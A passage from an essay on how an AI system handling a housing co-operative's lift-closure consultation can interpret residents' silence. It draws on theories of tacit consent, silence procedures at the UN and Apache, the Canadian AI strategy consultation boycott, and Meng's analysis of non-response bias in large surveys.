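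Neither model shows that a person's silence is freely chosen. In the calculus of voting, $C$ can include anything the person stands to lose by answering. If the frightened resident expects the chair to retaliate in a way that would cost £2,000, silence is rational under the formula, but a hostage's silence is rational too. To find out whether someone has chosen to stay out, the assistant has to know what they stood to lose by answering and who would have been responsible for the loss.

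### The conditions for informed disengagement

Informed disengagement means freely choosing not to take part while knowing that a decision is being made, what is at stake and how to respond. An assistant or its operator can use five conditions to check whether a case fits this definition.

1. **Awareness of the decision.** The person knows that a decision is coming and roughly when. A delivery receipt is weak evidence of this, and a reply of any kind is strong evidence.
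2. **Grasp of the stakes.** The person knows what each option would mean for them. A resident who saw only the subject line "lift maintenance" may be expecting a single morning on the stairs.
3. **A usable way to answer.** The person can reply in time, in a language and a form that they can manage. Toby Rollo, another contributor to the exchange with Brito Vieira and colleagues, points out that political institutions cater to people who speak, and that many children and people with disabilities do not have that option.
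4. **Freedom from reprisal.** Nobody with power over the person can punish them for answering, or for declining to.
5. **A decision not to answer.** The person has considered the invitation and turned it down.

An assistant can investigate the first four by looking at the person's circumstances. It cannot infer the fifth from an empty row, so it needs a positive sign, such as a resident pressing a button marked "I have read this and do not wish to take part". That removes most of the doubt. If a resident ignores the button too, the assistant still doesn't know why they are silent and should record them as unknown.

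The table runs all eight non-respondents through the conditions, using what the example tells us about them. The assistant would know much less.

| Who | Aware | Grasps stakes | Can answer | Free from reprisal | Decided not to | Informed disengagement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two households that missed the message | No | No | Not until they hear of it | Unknown | No | No |
| Resident in hospital | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | No | No |
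| Subtenant | No | No | No | Unknown | No | No |
| Resident who fears the chair | Yes | Probably | Not safely | No | Only under pressure | No |
| Resident who thinks it not worth the time | Yes | Needs checking | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, if they know it means six weeks |
| Resident who left it to the others | Yes | Needs checking | Yes | Probably | Yes, in writing | Yes, if they know it means six weeks |
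| Resident who is protesting | Yes | Probably | Yes | Needs checking | Yes | Yes, if free from reprisal |

At most three of the eight have made an informed choice to stay out. The other five need different things from the assistant, such as a note under the door, a later deadline, an invitation sent outside the mailing list, or a way to reply without the chair reading it.

People who fail the test can still be acting deliberately. Brito Vieira mentions refugees who withhold their names and origins to avoid deportation, making skilful use of one of their very few options. The frightened resident's silence may likewise be the best move available. The assistant should still not count it as a choice to stay out, because the resident might well choose differently if there were a safe way to answer.

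Passing the test doesn't prove that silence is an informed choice either. Gray borrows an example from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum of an affluent woman who has learned all her life to be submissive and never to question male authority. She may lack the words for the wrongs she has suffered, and she has adjusted her wishes to fit her circumstances. Nobody threatens her, she receives every message, and she could press the button without hesitation, so checking the five conditions would not reveal the problem. A partial remedy is to ask whether answering has ever made a difference. If the board has never changed a plan after an objection, residents who decline to object may have learned from experience that objecting has no effect, and the way to answer is usable only in the sense that they can submit a response.

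### Waiver and refusal

People who meet all five conditions can mean different things by staying out. A waiver leaves the choice to others. The resident who wrote that the others should decide has waived, and so, in effect, has the one who thinks the matter trivial, if they are content with whatever the others choose. A refusal rejects the process or the people who run it, as the protester's silence does.

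The difference affects what the assistant may say afterwards. If the co-operative requires at least 13 households to take part for a valid decision, it seems reasonable to count the resident who waived in writing, bringing the total from 12 to 13. Counting the protester would be wrong, since it would use a protest against the process to validate that process. The board can fairly tell the resident who waived that the other residents chose the plan on their behalf, but it can't fairly tell the protester the same.

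Neither a waiver nor a refusal releases the assistant from all its duties to the person.

People who choose not to take part still have interests that count. Brito Vieira uses two separate tests for whether anyone represents silent people acceptably. The domination test is whether those who decide respond to people's interests, and the displaced involvement test is whether people have any part in what others do in their name. Someone who waives gives up their part in one decision, but it doesn't follow that they have agreed to have their interests ignored. If the resident who left the decision to the others has a bad hip, the assistant should still allow for it. It should take the protester's interests into account too. Sinn Féin's constituents, for example, have to live under laws made at Westminster even though their MPs never sit there.

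Once someone has declined to take part, the assistant should stop asking. One message to confirm that it has understood is reasonable, but a weekly reminder implies that the person's answer was a mistake they should correct. After repeated reminders, a reply may not reflect the person's view, because some people will eventually click on anything to stop the messages. The only good reason to ask again is that the organisers have changed what the person objected to.

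A person who has chosen not to take part may change their mind at any time before the decision, without having to justify it. This follows from the warning that deliberate silence can turn into resignation, and from Gray's argument that silent people must be able to correct how others interpret their silence. A single line at the end of the confirmation would be enough to tell people they have this option.

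*A material change calls for fresh notice.* People who waive their say or refuse to take part do so for a particular decision, as it was described to them. Their answer no longer covers the plan if the closure grows from six weeks to 14 or the engineers switch to drilling at night, though it probably still does if the work slips by two days. A workable test is whether the change could give someone who sensibly stayed out a good reason to respond. Fresh notice means telling the person once what has changed and how to respond, then leaving them alone again.

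### Canada's AI strategy consultation

A large refusal took place in Canada in the autumn of 2025. The federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), held an online public consultation on a new national AI strategy from October 1 to 31. ISED said it invited founders, researchers, workers, creators, students, public servants and "community voices" to say how Canada could speed up the safe adoption of AI, help its AI companies grow, strengthen its digital infrastructure and build public trust. A 28-member task force also advised the government.

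An open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), announced that its signatories would "jointly refuse to participate in and validate" the consultation. One copy is dated November 6, after the consultation had closed, but some of the groups involved date the letter to October. The November copy lists 41 organisations and 123 individuals, many of them academics. The organisations include Amnesty International's Canadian sections, several women's shelter and disability groups, and the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association.

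The signatories objected that 30 days was too short, especially for groups with few resources. They also objected that the survey used leading language and prioritized business, and that the task force lacked representatives of human rights and civil liberties. They asked the government to extend the deadline to February 2, 2026, change the task force's membership and rewrite the survey. They said that experts among them had engaged in good faith with a similarly flawed consultation on an earlier AI bill and were no longer willing to do so. They said they would hold their own consultation in the meantime.

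Most of the conditions for informed disengagement are met. The signatories knew of the decision, described the stakes over several pages, and stated their choice in public. Nothing in the letter suggests that they feared reprisals for taking part. Whether they had a usable way to answer is less certain. A large organisation could have answered 26 questions in a month, but a small one may not have been able to say anything worthwhile in that time. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa also observes that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. She adds that the task force's own reports did not come out until early February, while the public got no extension. So for some of the smaller signatories, refusing may have resembled leaving the two-gender form blank, where the person declines to answer but also has no good answer available.

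The people who refused to take part were also rejecting the process, and they had a great deal to say. Their letter describes harms to workers, Indigenous peoples, women and the environment, among others, and officials could consider those points even if no one had entered them in the survey.

Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026) reports that the government published its summary of the responses on February 2. The signatories had wanted the deadline extended to that same day. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 participants and 64,600 responses, which the department sorted with the help of four companies' language models. Some civil society groups participated, according to Digital Journal, so the signatories did not speak for the whole sector when they wrote that "Canadian civil society" declined to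 take part.

The alternative, the People's Consultation on AI, opened in January. BCCLA's *Civil society launches People's Consultation on AI today* (2026) describes it as a response to the short deadline, the survey's emphasis on economic benefits and the use of AI to assess the replies. It accepted submissions until March 15, according to Citizen Lab's *People's Consultation on AI Now Accepting Submissions* (2026). The organisers later forwarded the submissions to parliamentary committees and federal officials. They also had to deal with silence themselves, and in one email asking for submissions they promised to stop writing to anyone who said they wanted no more messages.

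### Does honouring a refusal let organisers ignore their critics?

Suppose the three households that voted against closing the lift had joined the protest instead. The assistant would have nine replies, all in favour, and the board could announce that everyone who answered supported the plan. The critics' refusal would have made the result look better for the board than if they had voted and lost. A cynical board might even prefer to run a consultation so badly that its opponents refuse to take part.

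Parts of the Canadian case illustrate this worry. ISED wrote that human reviewers had ensured "comprehensive representation of all perspectives", in a passage that BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* quotes and criticises. Even careful reviewers could not have found views that people had withheld from the survey. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, criticised the government for what it left unsaid about the results. When the strategy appeared on June 4, 2026, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) described it as "built on extensive national consultations".

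*Solomon says new federal AI strategy will track impact on jobs* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that in May the minister responsible said he was still consulting and had recently met labour leaders, environmentalists and young people. In July the government opened a new consultation, on AI transparency, and gave people two months to respond (ISED, *Government of Canada launches public consultation on AI transparency*, 2026). This consultation covered a new question, so an earlier refusal is no reason to leave anyone off the invitation list. Nobody knows what the government would have done without the letter, so the letter shouldn't be credited with any of this. Nor does anyone know whether the signatories would have achieved more by filling in the survey.

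The objection does show that organisers who respect a refusal should still record it. In the altered lift case, an honest report would list nine households that support the closure, four that refused to take part because of how the board runs consultations, and seven that have given no view. It would also include any reasons the protesters gave. This would make clear that the nine households don't represent the whole building and that the other eleven can't be counted as silent supporters.

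Counting the refusers as votes against the plan would also be a mistake. An empty Sinn Féin seat isn't a vote against any particular bill, and the protester in the building may want the lift replaced as soon as possible. The protester objects to the board's conduct, and the board is badly placed to judge that complaint. If the assistant reports only to the chair, the chair can remove the line about the four refusals before anyone else sees it. The assistant should send the same report to every household, including those that refused, but this will work only if the co-operative has set up the assistant to answer to its members as well as to the board.

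## When does silence count as consent?

An assistant can announce in advance how it will interpret silence. If the lift assistant had ended its message with "I will proceed on Friday unless you object", the board could claim that the eight who gave no preference had agreed to the closure. The board would be relying on tacit consent, which people give by not objecting when conditions make that a choice. The claim holds only for people who meet those conditions, so someone has to check who in the building does.

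### Simmons's boardroom

Philosophers' interest in tacit consent owes a lot to John Locke, who argued in the 17th century that people tacitly consent to a country's government by owning land there or even by travelling on its roads. In *Tacit consent and political obligation*, A. John Simmons (1976) rejected this as absurd, because it would mean people could consent without intending to. But he thought genuine tacit consent was fairly common outside politics.

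In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), Simmons describes a company chairman who ends a board meeting by announcing that the next one will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday time, and that everyone must attend. He asks whether anyone objects, and nobody speaks. By keeping quiet, the board members give him a right to move the meeting that he would not normally have, and they take on an obligation to attend. Simmons compares their silence to shouting "aye". Silence is a different way of expressing consent, but it binds them just as much.

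He gives five conditions for silence to count:

1. It is clear that consent is in question, and the person knows this.
2. There is a definite and reasonably long period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not be extremely damaging to the person.

Someone who doesn't know what is going on, how to object or when the deadline falls may be silent only because communication has broken down. Simmons's other two conditions are that objecting must be reasonably easy and must not bring severe consequences. In his examples of failure, a chairman asks objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow, a board's traditions require them to do a perfect back handspring, and a chairman who is also the local magistrate imprisons anyone who disagrees.

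Fear has to be fairly serious before it prevents consent. Simmons thinks that board members who are merely nervous about speaking to the chairman, or who worry that he won't drive them to the station afterwards, still consent by keeping quiet. The silence of the resident who fears the co-operative's chair could therefore count if the worst that could happen is an awkward conversation, but not if the chair might have them evicted. An assistant will seldom know which situation the resident is closer to.

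Tacit consent also doesn't show that someone likes the plan. A board member who hates Tuesdays but stays silent to avoid being the only objector has still consented. So even if a resident's silence met all five conditions, the board could say only that the resident had consented to the closure, and could not add them to the nine households in favour.

Simmons also distinguishes giving consent from acting in a way that suggests you would have given it. An AI system may be able to predict accurately from a resident's old messages that they wouldn't mind, but the resident still has not agreed to anything.

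### What does the silent person have to believe?

*Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* quotes a definition from Raz's 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* that depends less on people's motives. On Raz's view, people consent when they act, or refrain from acting, in the belief that this will change what somebody else may or must do. They must also believe that it will have this effect because they hold that belief, and that observers will understand it this way. They don't have to aim at the change. For example, someone who enters a park after reading that all visitors must obey certain rules consents to those rules, even though they probably came to enjoy the park.

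Suppose the resident who thinks the lift isn't worth the time reads the assistant's message, understands that silence will allow the work to go ahead, and goes back to cooking dinner. Raz would say this resident has consented. Simmons requires an intention to consent, which is harder to find in someone who only wanted to get on with dinner. If the resident took "I will proceed on Friday" for an announcement rather than a request for permission, there is no consent on either view.

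In *Unintentional Consent*, Terence Rajivan Edward thinks that both accounts require too much. He adds a daydreamer to the boardroom, who could have listened but misses both the announcement and the call for objections. He points out that it would be quite normal to tell this person later that they consented by not objecting and now have to come. Edward would replace the requirement of intention with one of responsibility, so that people who give the sign of consent are excused only if giving it wasn't their fault.

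Whether silence counts as consent for the two households that missed the message then depends on why they missed it. A household that hasn't opened a message from the co-operative in a year resembles the daydreamer, but one whose spam filter caught the message doesn't. Simmons moved partly towards this view in *Consent* (1998), his entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he excuses people's ignorance of crucial facts only if they were not negligent. But he still requires the intention to consent.

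Edward also argues that people can agree beforehand that their silence will count, which is probably more useful to a co-operative. If everyone who joins a board accepts that clear proposals bind any member who doesn't object, a member who was daydreaming has no grounds for complaint. The co-operative could write a similar rule into its terms of membership, but it wouldn't cover the subtenant, who never signed them. Edward allows that some obligations may be too weighty to arise by accident, and the same caution seems right here. Such a rule is easier to defend for repainting the stairwell than for taking away the lift from someone who can't manage the stairs.

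### Is silence too ambiguous?

Another objection is that silence is ambiguous. The philosopher Tom Dougherty argues that consent, like a promise, requires a person both to have the right attitude and to communicate it to whoever needs to know. If he is right, silence looks like a poor way to consent.

In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) reply that Dougherty is right about promises but wrong about consent. They think consent is just an attitude, so it can exist without anyone communicating it. On their view, a resident who is privately willing to let the work go ahead has already consented, even if their silence is ambiguous.

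This reply saves silent consent in principle, but it doesn't help the assistant much. The assistant cannot observe attitudes, and an empty row is as ambiguous when treated as evidence of an attitude as when treated as a message. A better answer is that silence is less ambiguous after a clear question. When a chairman has just asked a boardroom for objections and is waiting for a reply, the question limits what silence can mean, and he can see whether people are paying attention. An assistant can ask an equally clear question by email, but it can't see whether the recipients are paying attention.

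### Silence procedures and lazy consensus

Some institutions rely on silence every week. Diplomats at NATO, the European Union and elsewhere use a silence procedure, in which a text counts as adopted unless someone objects before a deadline. The UN General Assembly turned to it in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped it from meeting. The UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) sets out the rules:

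1. The Assembly's president sends the draft to all member states and gives them at least 72 hours. The letter must include the exact time by which they have to object, the English text, and any available information about the cost.
2. If nobody objects, the president writes again to confirm that the Assembly has adopted the text.
3. If anyone does object, the president informs every state that the silence has been broken. The draft can go back for more consultation, and a revised version can then go through another round.

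States that let a text pass can still publish a statement explaining their position, so they don't have to choose between blocking it and appearing to endorse every word.

The Assembly adopted this procedure by silence too. Its president proposed it on March 24 with a deadline of noon on March 27, received no objections, and put it into effect at 12:01 (UN General Assembly, 2020). In June the president circulated a draft, *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly, excluding elections* (2020), which would have let the Assembly vote without meeting in person, but it failed because at least one state objected.

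The procedure meets most of Simmons's conditions for the people it addresses. Ambassadors know what silence means, and they have staff to watch for letters. According to Social Watch's *COVID-19 & UN Silence Procedure* (2020), the 72 hours give them time to consult their capitals. The procedure is weakest on the consequences of objecting, because a state that breaks the silence may look obstructive and find itself isolated. Simmons would presumably treat that as mere nervousness in most cases, though a small state that depends on a larger one for aid could have more to lose. The procedure doesn't meet these conditions for the people the ambassadors represent, since most of them never hear of the letter.

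Programmers have a less formal version called lazy consensus. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, tells contributors to state what they intend to do in a public email and wait, usually for 72 hours. If nobody objects, they can go ahead. The Foundation allows this long because contributors are busy and live in different time zones. The *Decision making process* of DataLad, an open-source project, requires at least 96 hours and does not allow lazy consensus for some kinds of decision.

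These rules work well for active contributors, who read the mailing list and know the convention, but less well for anyone else. Apache expects objectors to give a legitimate reason, and a contributor who vetoes a code change must provide a technical justification. A programmer can do that in a few lines, but somebody who only knows that the program has become harder to use may find it very difficult. Most people who use a program have probably never seen its developers' mailing list, so the developers can't infer anything from these users' silence there.

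Apache limits the damage by restricting what silence can authorise. Contributors who rely on lazy consensus, which treats silence as consent, must be ready to undo their work if a valid objection arrives later. They can do this because the project keeps every earlier version of its code. *How Apache projects use consensus* reserves votes for important decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a new version of the software. A release needs at least three votes in favour and more votes for than against, and silence doesn't count as a vote either way.

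Rescheduling an engineer's inspection of the lift is like a change to the code, since the assistant can change the appointment back. The six-week closure is more like a release, since its effect on residents who had to use the stairs can't be reversed.

### Do people who mind actually object?

Silence procedures assume that people who mind will object. Research on defaults, the options that take effect if someone does nothing, gives some reason to doubt this. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 results from 35 articles, covering 73,675 people. Each result compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it.

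People were more likely to end up with an option when it was the default. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which came to about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. Suppose 100 people receive a form with a box to tick if they agree, and 40 tick it. If another 100 similar people had to tick the box to object, an effect of that size would mean that about 67 would be recorded as agreeing, 27 more than before, because of the form's wording.

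Many of these 27 people may have no firm view, and others may take the default as advice, so they aren't necessarily secret opponents. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had stronger effects when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. People could easily read "I will proceed on Friday" as both.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its average suggests. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were negative. White, Jiang and Albarracín note in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

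Journals may also prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that this had inflated their average, though they warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary so much. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for the problem in a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes in how organisers present a choice. The average effect of changing the structure of a choice, a category that includes defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12 or 0.23, depending on the method, and it was no longer clear whether there was an average effect.

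So the 27 points are not a sound basis for predicting how many of the 20 households would go along with a default. The studies also mostly cover choices people make for themselves, not decisions about a shared lift. But they show that inaction can depend on how the question is set up, so silence is weak evidence of what a person wants.

Tight deadlines may make this worse. In four experiments by White and colleagues, giving people less time to decide increased the advantage of defaults that led to action. A notice that arrives on Thursday evening and expires on Friday leaves people little time to object, and if the experimental result carries over to deadlines measured in days, it also makes them more likely to go along with the plan.

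### "I will proceed on Friday unless you object"

This notice is poor by Simmons's conditions. Residents can't tell from it whether their silence will count as agreement, what time on Friday the deadline is, or who will read their objections. If the chair reads them, objecting may not be safe.

Residents also can't tell what effect an objection would have. At the UN, one objection is enough to stop a text. Three households have already voted against closing the lift, so under the same rule the assistant could not proceed on Friday, whatever the other eight did. If it means to follow the majority of those who reply, the most it could infer from a resident's silence is that they accept the majority's decision. This assumes less than inferring that they agree to the closure, and is more plausible.

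A better notice might read:

> To everyone who lives in this building: The co-operative proposes to close the lift for six weeks, from Monday 1 March to Sunday 11 April. Please reply by 6 p.m. on Friday 12 February, using the buttons in the email, the paper slip or the phone number below. You can agree, object, leave the choice to the others, or decline to take part, and you don't have to give a reason. Your reply will go to the co-operative's outside accountant, and the board will see only the totals. If you were handed this notice in person and don't reply, I will assume you accept the decision of the majority of residents who do. If nobody was able to hand it to you, I will record no view for you. I will act on the result on Monday 15 February. If the work goes ahead, I can cancel it without charge until Monday 22 February, so please tell me before then if something stopped you from replying.

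The co-operative would email this notice two weeks before the deadline and ask someone who isn't on the board to take a paper copy to each flat. The table compares the two notices. Here, silence "binds" someone if they could not fairly complain later that the assistant went ahead without their agreement.

| Who | Does silence bind them under the original notice? | Does silence bind them under the new notice? |
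|---|---|---|
| Two households that missed the message | No, they don't know about it | Yes, if they receive and read the paper copy |
| Resident in hospital | No | No |
| Subtenant | No, the email never reached them | Yes, if they receive and read the paper copy |
| Resident who fears the chair | Only if they understood that the assistant was asking permission, and the chair could not do them serious harm | Yes, if they read it and either trust the accountant to keep replies private or have nothing serious to fear |
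| Resident who thinks it not worth the time | Only if they understood that the assistant was asking permission | Yes, if they read it |
| Resident who left it to the others | No, but their written reply does | No, but their written reply does |
| Resident who is protesting | No | No |

Under the original notice, silence binds at most two of the eight. Under the new one it could bind five.

The protester's case shows that the five conditions are not enough by themselves. The protester has told everyone that their silence is a refusal, yet a board with a checklist could conclude that they had consented, because they know about the plan and the deadline, can object easily, and may have nothing to fear. They don't intend to consent, which Simmons requires, or expect observers to take their silence for consent, which Raz requires. They may still have to live with the closure because they accepted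 the co-operative's rules when they joined, but the board shouldn't describe that obligation of membership as agreement to this plan.

The resident in hospital needs a later deadline or someone to act for them, and no wording can replace either.

Privacy is the hardest promise to keep, because in a building with 20 households, a chair who knows how most of the neighbours voted could work out the rest from the totals. If the frightened resident realises this, the new notice leaves them no better off than the old one, so the assistant should not treat their silence as acceptance.

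Lazy consensus depends on everyone who cares about a project watching what happens, and an assistant can write notices much faster than 20 households can read them. If it sent one every day, residents would soon stop opening even good notices, and their silence would again show only that they hadn't read them. The co-operative would do better to let the assistant rely on silence for small things it can undo, such as moving the inspection by a day, and to require a vote for the closure.

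## What can be inferred about people who did not answer?

A clear notice can settle whether the assistant may go ahead without a resident's reply, but the assistant still won't know what that resident wanted. If the board asks how many of the 20 households support closing the lift, the assistant knows the views of only the 12 that answered.

### What the answers alone establish

Nine of the 12 households that replied support the closure. If none of the eight that did not reply supports it, total support is nine out of 20, or 45 per cent. If all eight do, it is 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent. The true figure must lie between these bounds, assuming only that the 12 replied honestly.

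The gap between the bounds is 40 percentage points, which is the share of households that gave no preference. The assistant can narrow it only by getting more answers or by making assumptions about those households.

Wide bounds can still be enough for a decision. The closure has majority support if at least two of the eight silent households favour it, so the assistant doesn't need the exact figure. If the co-operative's rules required two-thirds of all households, at least five of the eight would have to favour it, and the 12 replies would leave the result much less certain.

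In a large population, the bounds are often too wide to be useful. If 100,000 people out of a million reply to a consultation and 60 per cent of them approve, support in the whole population could be anywhere from 6 to 96 per cent. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about the 900,000 people who did not reply.

### Why answers go missing

Statisticians usually sort these assumptions into three cases, building on Donald Rubin's 1976 work. Answers are missing completely at random if failing to answer has nothing to do with people's opinions or circumstances. This would be true in the lift case if a faulty mail server had lost eight messages by chance. The 12 replies would then be a random sample of the building, and 75 per cent would be a reasonable but rough estimate of total support.

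Answers are missing at random, given known traits, if those traits account for the difference between people who replied and people who didn't. Suppose ten households live on the lower floors of a building and ten on the upper floors. Eight of the lower households replied, all in favour. Four of the upper households replied, one in favour and three against. The replies overrepresent the lower households, who can manage without a lift.

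Reweighting can correct this. Each lower-floor reply stands for 10/8 = 1.25 households, and each upper-floor reply for 10/4 = 2.5. Estimated support is then 8 × 1.25 + 1 × 2.5 = 12.5 households, or 62.5 per cent. The calculation assumes that, on each floor, the silent households hold the same mix of opinions as those that replied.

If that assumption fails, the answers are "missing not at random". Suppose the eight missing households include two supporters, both on the lower floors, and six opponents, all on the upper floors. True support is then 11 out of 20, or 55 per cent, so the weighted estimate is still 7.5 percentage points too high. Reweighting gave the upper floors their proper share of the total, but it represented them using only the opinions of the four upstairs households that were willing and able to reply.

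With so few households, chance could explain the difference. But there could also be a common cause, such as an illness that makes the stairs difficult and keeps people from answering their email. If the assistant knew who was ill, it could weight its estimate by illness too, and the answers might then be missing at random. This works only if some of the ill people have replied, because the assistant can't give extra weight to a group with no replies.

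Non-response is informative when it is correlated with what people would have said or with what they stand to lose. The second correlation matters even when the percentages are right. Suppose 12 of 20 people reply to a question about a proposed closure, and nine of them support it. If the other eight would have split six to two in favour, then 75 per cent is exactly correct. But if the two missing opponents both use wheelchairs, an assistant relying on the replies will still underestimate the harm the closure would do.

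### Meng's identity

The size of the error depends on how closely answering is related to opinion. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for it. Let $G$ be 1 for a household that favours the closure and 0 for one that doesn't, and let $R$ be 1 for a household that answered and 0 for one that didn't. If $n$ households out of $N$ answered, then

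$$\bar G_n-\bar G_N=\rho_{R,G}\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma_G$$

The left side is the error, meaning average support among those who answered minus average support among everyone. On the right, $\rho_{R,G}$ is the correlation between answering and opinion. The square root measures how much of the population is missing, and $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of opinion, which is largest when people are evenly divided.

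The formula follows from the definition of an average. Support among those who answered is the average of $R\times G$ over all households, divided by the average of $R$, which is $n/N$. Subtracting true support leaves the covariance of $R$ and $G$ divided by $n/N$. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives Meng's three terms. He stresses that this is pure algebra and holds however people came to answer, provided that the recorded answers are true.

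In the lift case, if the missing eight would have split two in favour and six against, the error is 75 − 55 = 20 points. The square root is $\sqrt{8/12}$, or 0.82, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}$, or 0.50, so the correlation must be about 0.49. In this scenario, nine of the building's 11 supporters answered, but only three of its nine opponents did.

The table shows the correlation for other ways in which the eight could have split.

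| The missing eight | True support | Error in the 75 per cent figure | Correlation between answering and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for, 0 against | 85% | 10 points too low | −0.34 |
| 6 for, 2 against | 75% | None | 0 |
| 4 for, 4 against | 65% | 10 points too high | 0.26 |
| 2 for, 6 against | 55% | 20 points too high | 0.49 |
| 0 for, 8 against | 45% | 30 points too high | 0.74 |

The assistant can't work out which row is correct from the replies. As Meng points out, the replies come only from people who answered, so they hold no direct information about how answering relates to opinion. He suggests borrowing an estimate from similar cases in which the true result later became known. If an earlier email poll of the building was followed by a ballot in which all 20 households voted, the assistant could calculate the correlation for that poll and apply it to this one. It would have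 to assume that people's reasons for not answering have stayed much the same.

### How much are 100,000 answers worth?

In a large population, a correlation far smaller than 0.49 can make an enormous number of answers almost worthless. Meng measures this with the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate on average. With $f=n/N$ as the share of people who answered, it is approximately

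$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho_{R,G}^2}$$

Suppose 100,000 of a city's million residents answer a consultation, and the correlation between answering and approving is 0.02. The effective sample size is (0.1/0.9) × (1/0.0004), or about 278. If the city is evenly divided, a correlation of 0.02 means 10.6 per cent of supporters answered and 9.4 per cent of opponents. Hardly anyone would notice that difference, but it raises measured support from 50 per cent to 53. The usual margin of error for 100,000 random answers is about 0.3 points, so the organisers would be very confident in a figure that is wrong by ten times that margin.

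Collecting more answers is an inefficient remedy. The city could raise the effective sample size from 278 to 1,111 by halving the correlation, without collecting more answers. If the correlation stayed at 0.02, it would need about 308,000 answers to reach the same effective sample size.

Random selection keeps the correlation close to zero, especially in large populations. Its typical size is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$ for a population of $N$, which is 0.23 for 20 households and 0.001 for a million people. The lift's correlation of 0.49 is about twice the typical size for 20 households, while the city's 0.02 is 20 times the typical size for a million people. Chance could explain the co-operative's correlation, but the city's shows a problem with who answers.

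Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting that plan to the survey, so Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to answer. With a correlation that size, answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

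A large set of records can still be more accurate than a small random survey. Meng compares a random 1 per cent sample in which 60 per cent reply with non-random records covering 80 per cent of the population. The records give the more accurate average unless their correlation is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. If they covered only half of the population, the threshold would fall to about 13. An assistant choosing between a log of what most residents do and interviews with a carefully selected few would need a rough estimate of both correlations.

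Weights can help by reducing the correlation, but Meng shows that uneven weights enlarge the error unless that reduction is large enough to compensate. The ideal weight is one divided by the person's chance of answering, and nobody knows that chance for people who decide for themselves whether to answer.

### Two large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination

In a rare check of large surveys against official records, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of first vaccine doses. Delphi-Facebook, which recruited Facebook users, had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 per round, and a panel run by Axios and the polling company Ipsos had about 1,000.

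By May, Delphi-Facebook was overestimating the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. The small Axios–Ipsos panel was off by about four points. In April, Delphi-Facebook's effective sample size was less than ten.

Part of the reason was that the survey underrepresented adults with no more than a high-school education. They made up 39 per cent of the population but 21 per cent of Delphi-Facebook's weighted sample, and they were less likely than graduates to have had a vaccine. Delphi-Facebook did not weight its answers by education or race.

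Household Pulse weighted its responses for both education and race. In one March round, only 14 per cent of its respondents had no more than a high-school education, and weighting raised their share to the correct 39 per cent. Yet in late May the survey overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points. One would expect this if vaccinated people were more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same education and race. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political allegiance or living in a rural area might explain such a difference, but neither survey weighted for them.

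Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets to members without internet access at home. When the researchers reweighted one round of its answers using only age and gender, as Delphi-Facebook did, the result overestimated vaccination by two points, compared with 11 for Delphi-Facebook. Careful recruitment seems to have mattered more than the choice of weights. For the lift assistant, sending a paper notice to the two households that missed the email would probably help more than a complicated correction afterwards.

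A published reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objects that Meng's framework leaves out survey errors other than biased sampling and cannot establish whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. Bradley and colleagues calculated the correlation from the total error, so it includes any mistakes or lies about vaccination as well as non-response. They found that both large surveys also overestimated how quickly vaccination was rising. They acknowledge that small surveys can be just as wrong, and two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked also missed the official figure.

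Later work found similar problems in India and Germany. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that an Indian survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37 per cent, while one with 2,700 had an average error of 14 per cent. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points. Most of the surveys overestimated vaccination, but seven of the eight earliest underestimated it. So it isn't safe to assume that two surveys err in the same direction, even when the question is the same.

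### Who supplies the preferences that train AI systems?

AI developers have the same problem when they collect people's preferences, and they rarely have official records to check them against. The problem also arises when they learn from whatever data people leave behind. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), which examines the limits of such passively collected data, likens its results to Meng's finding that more data does little to correct bad sampling.

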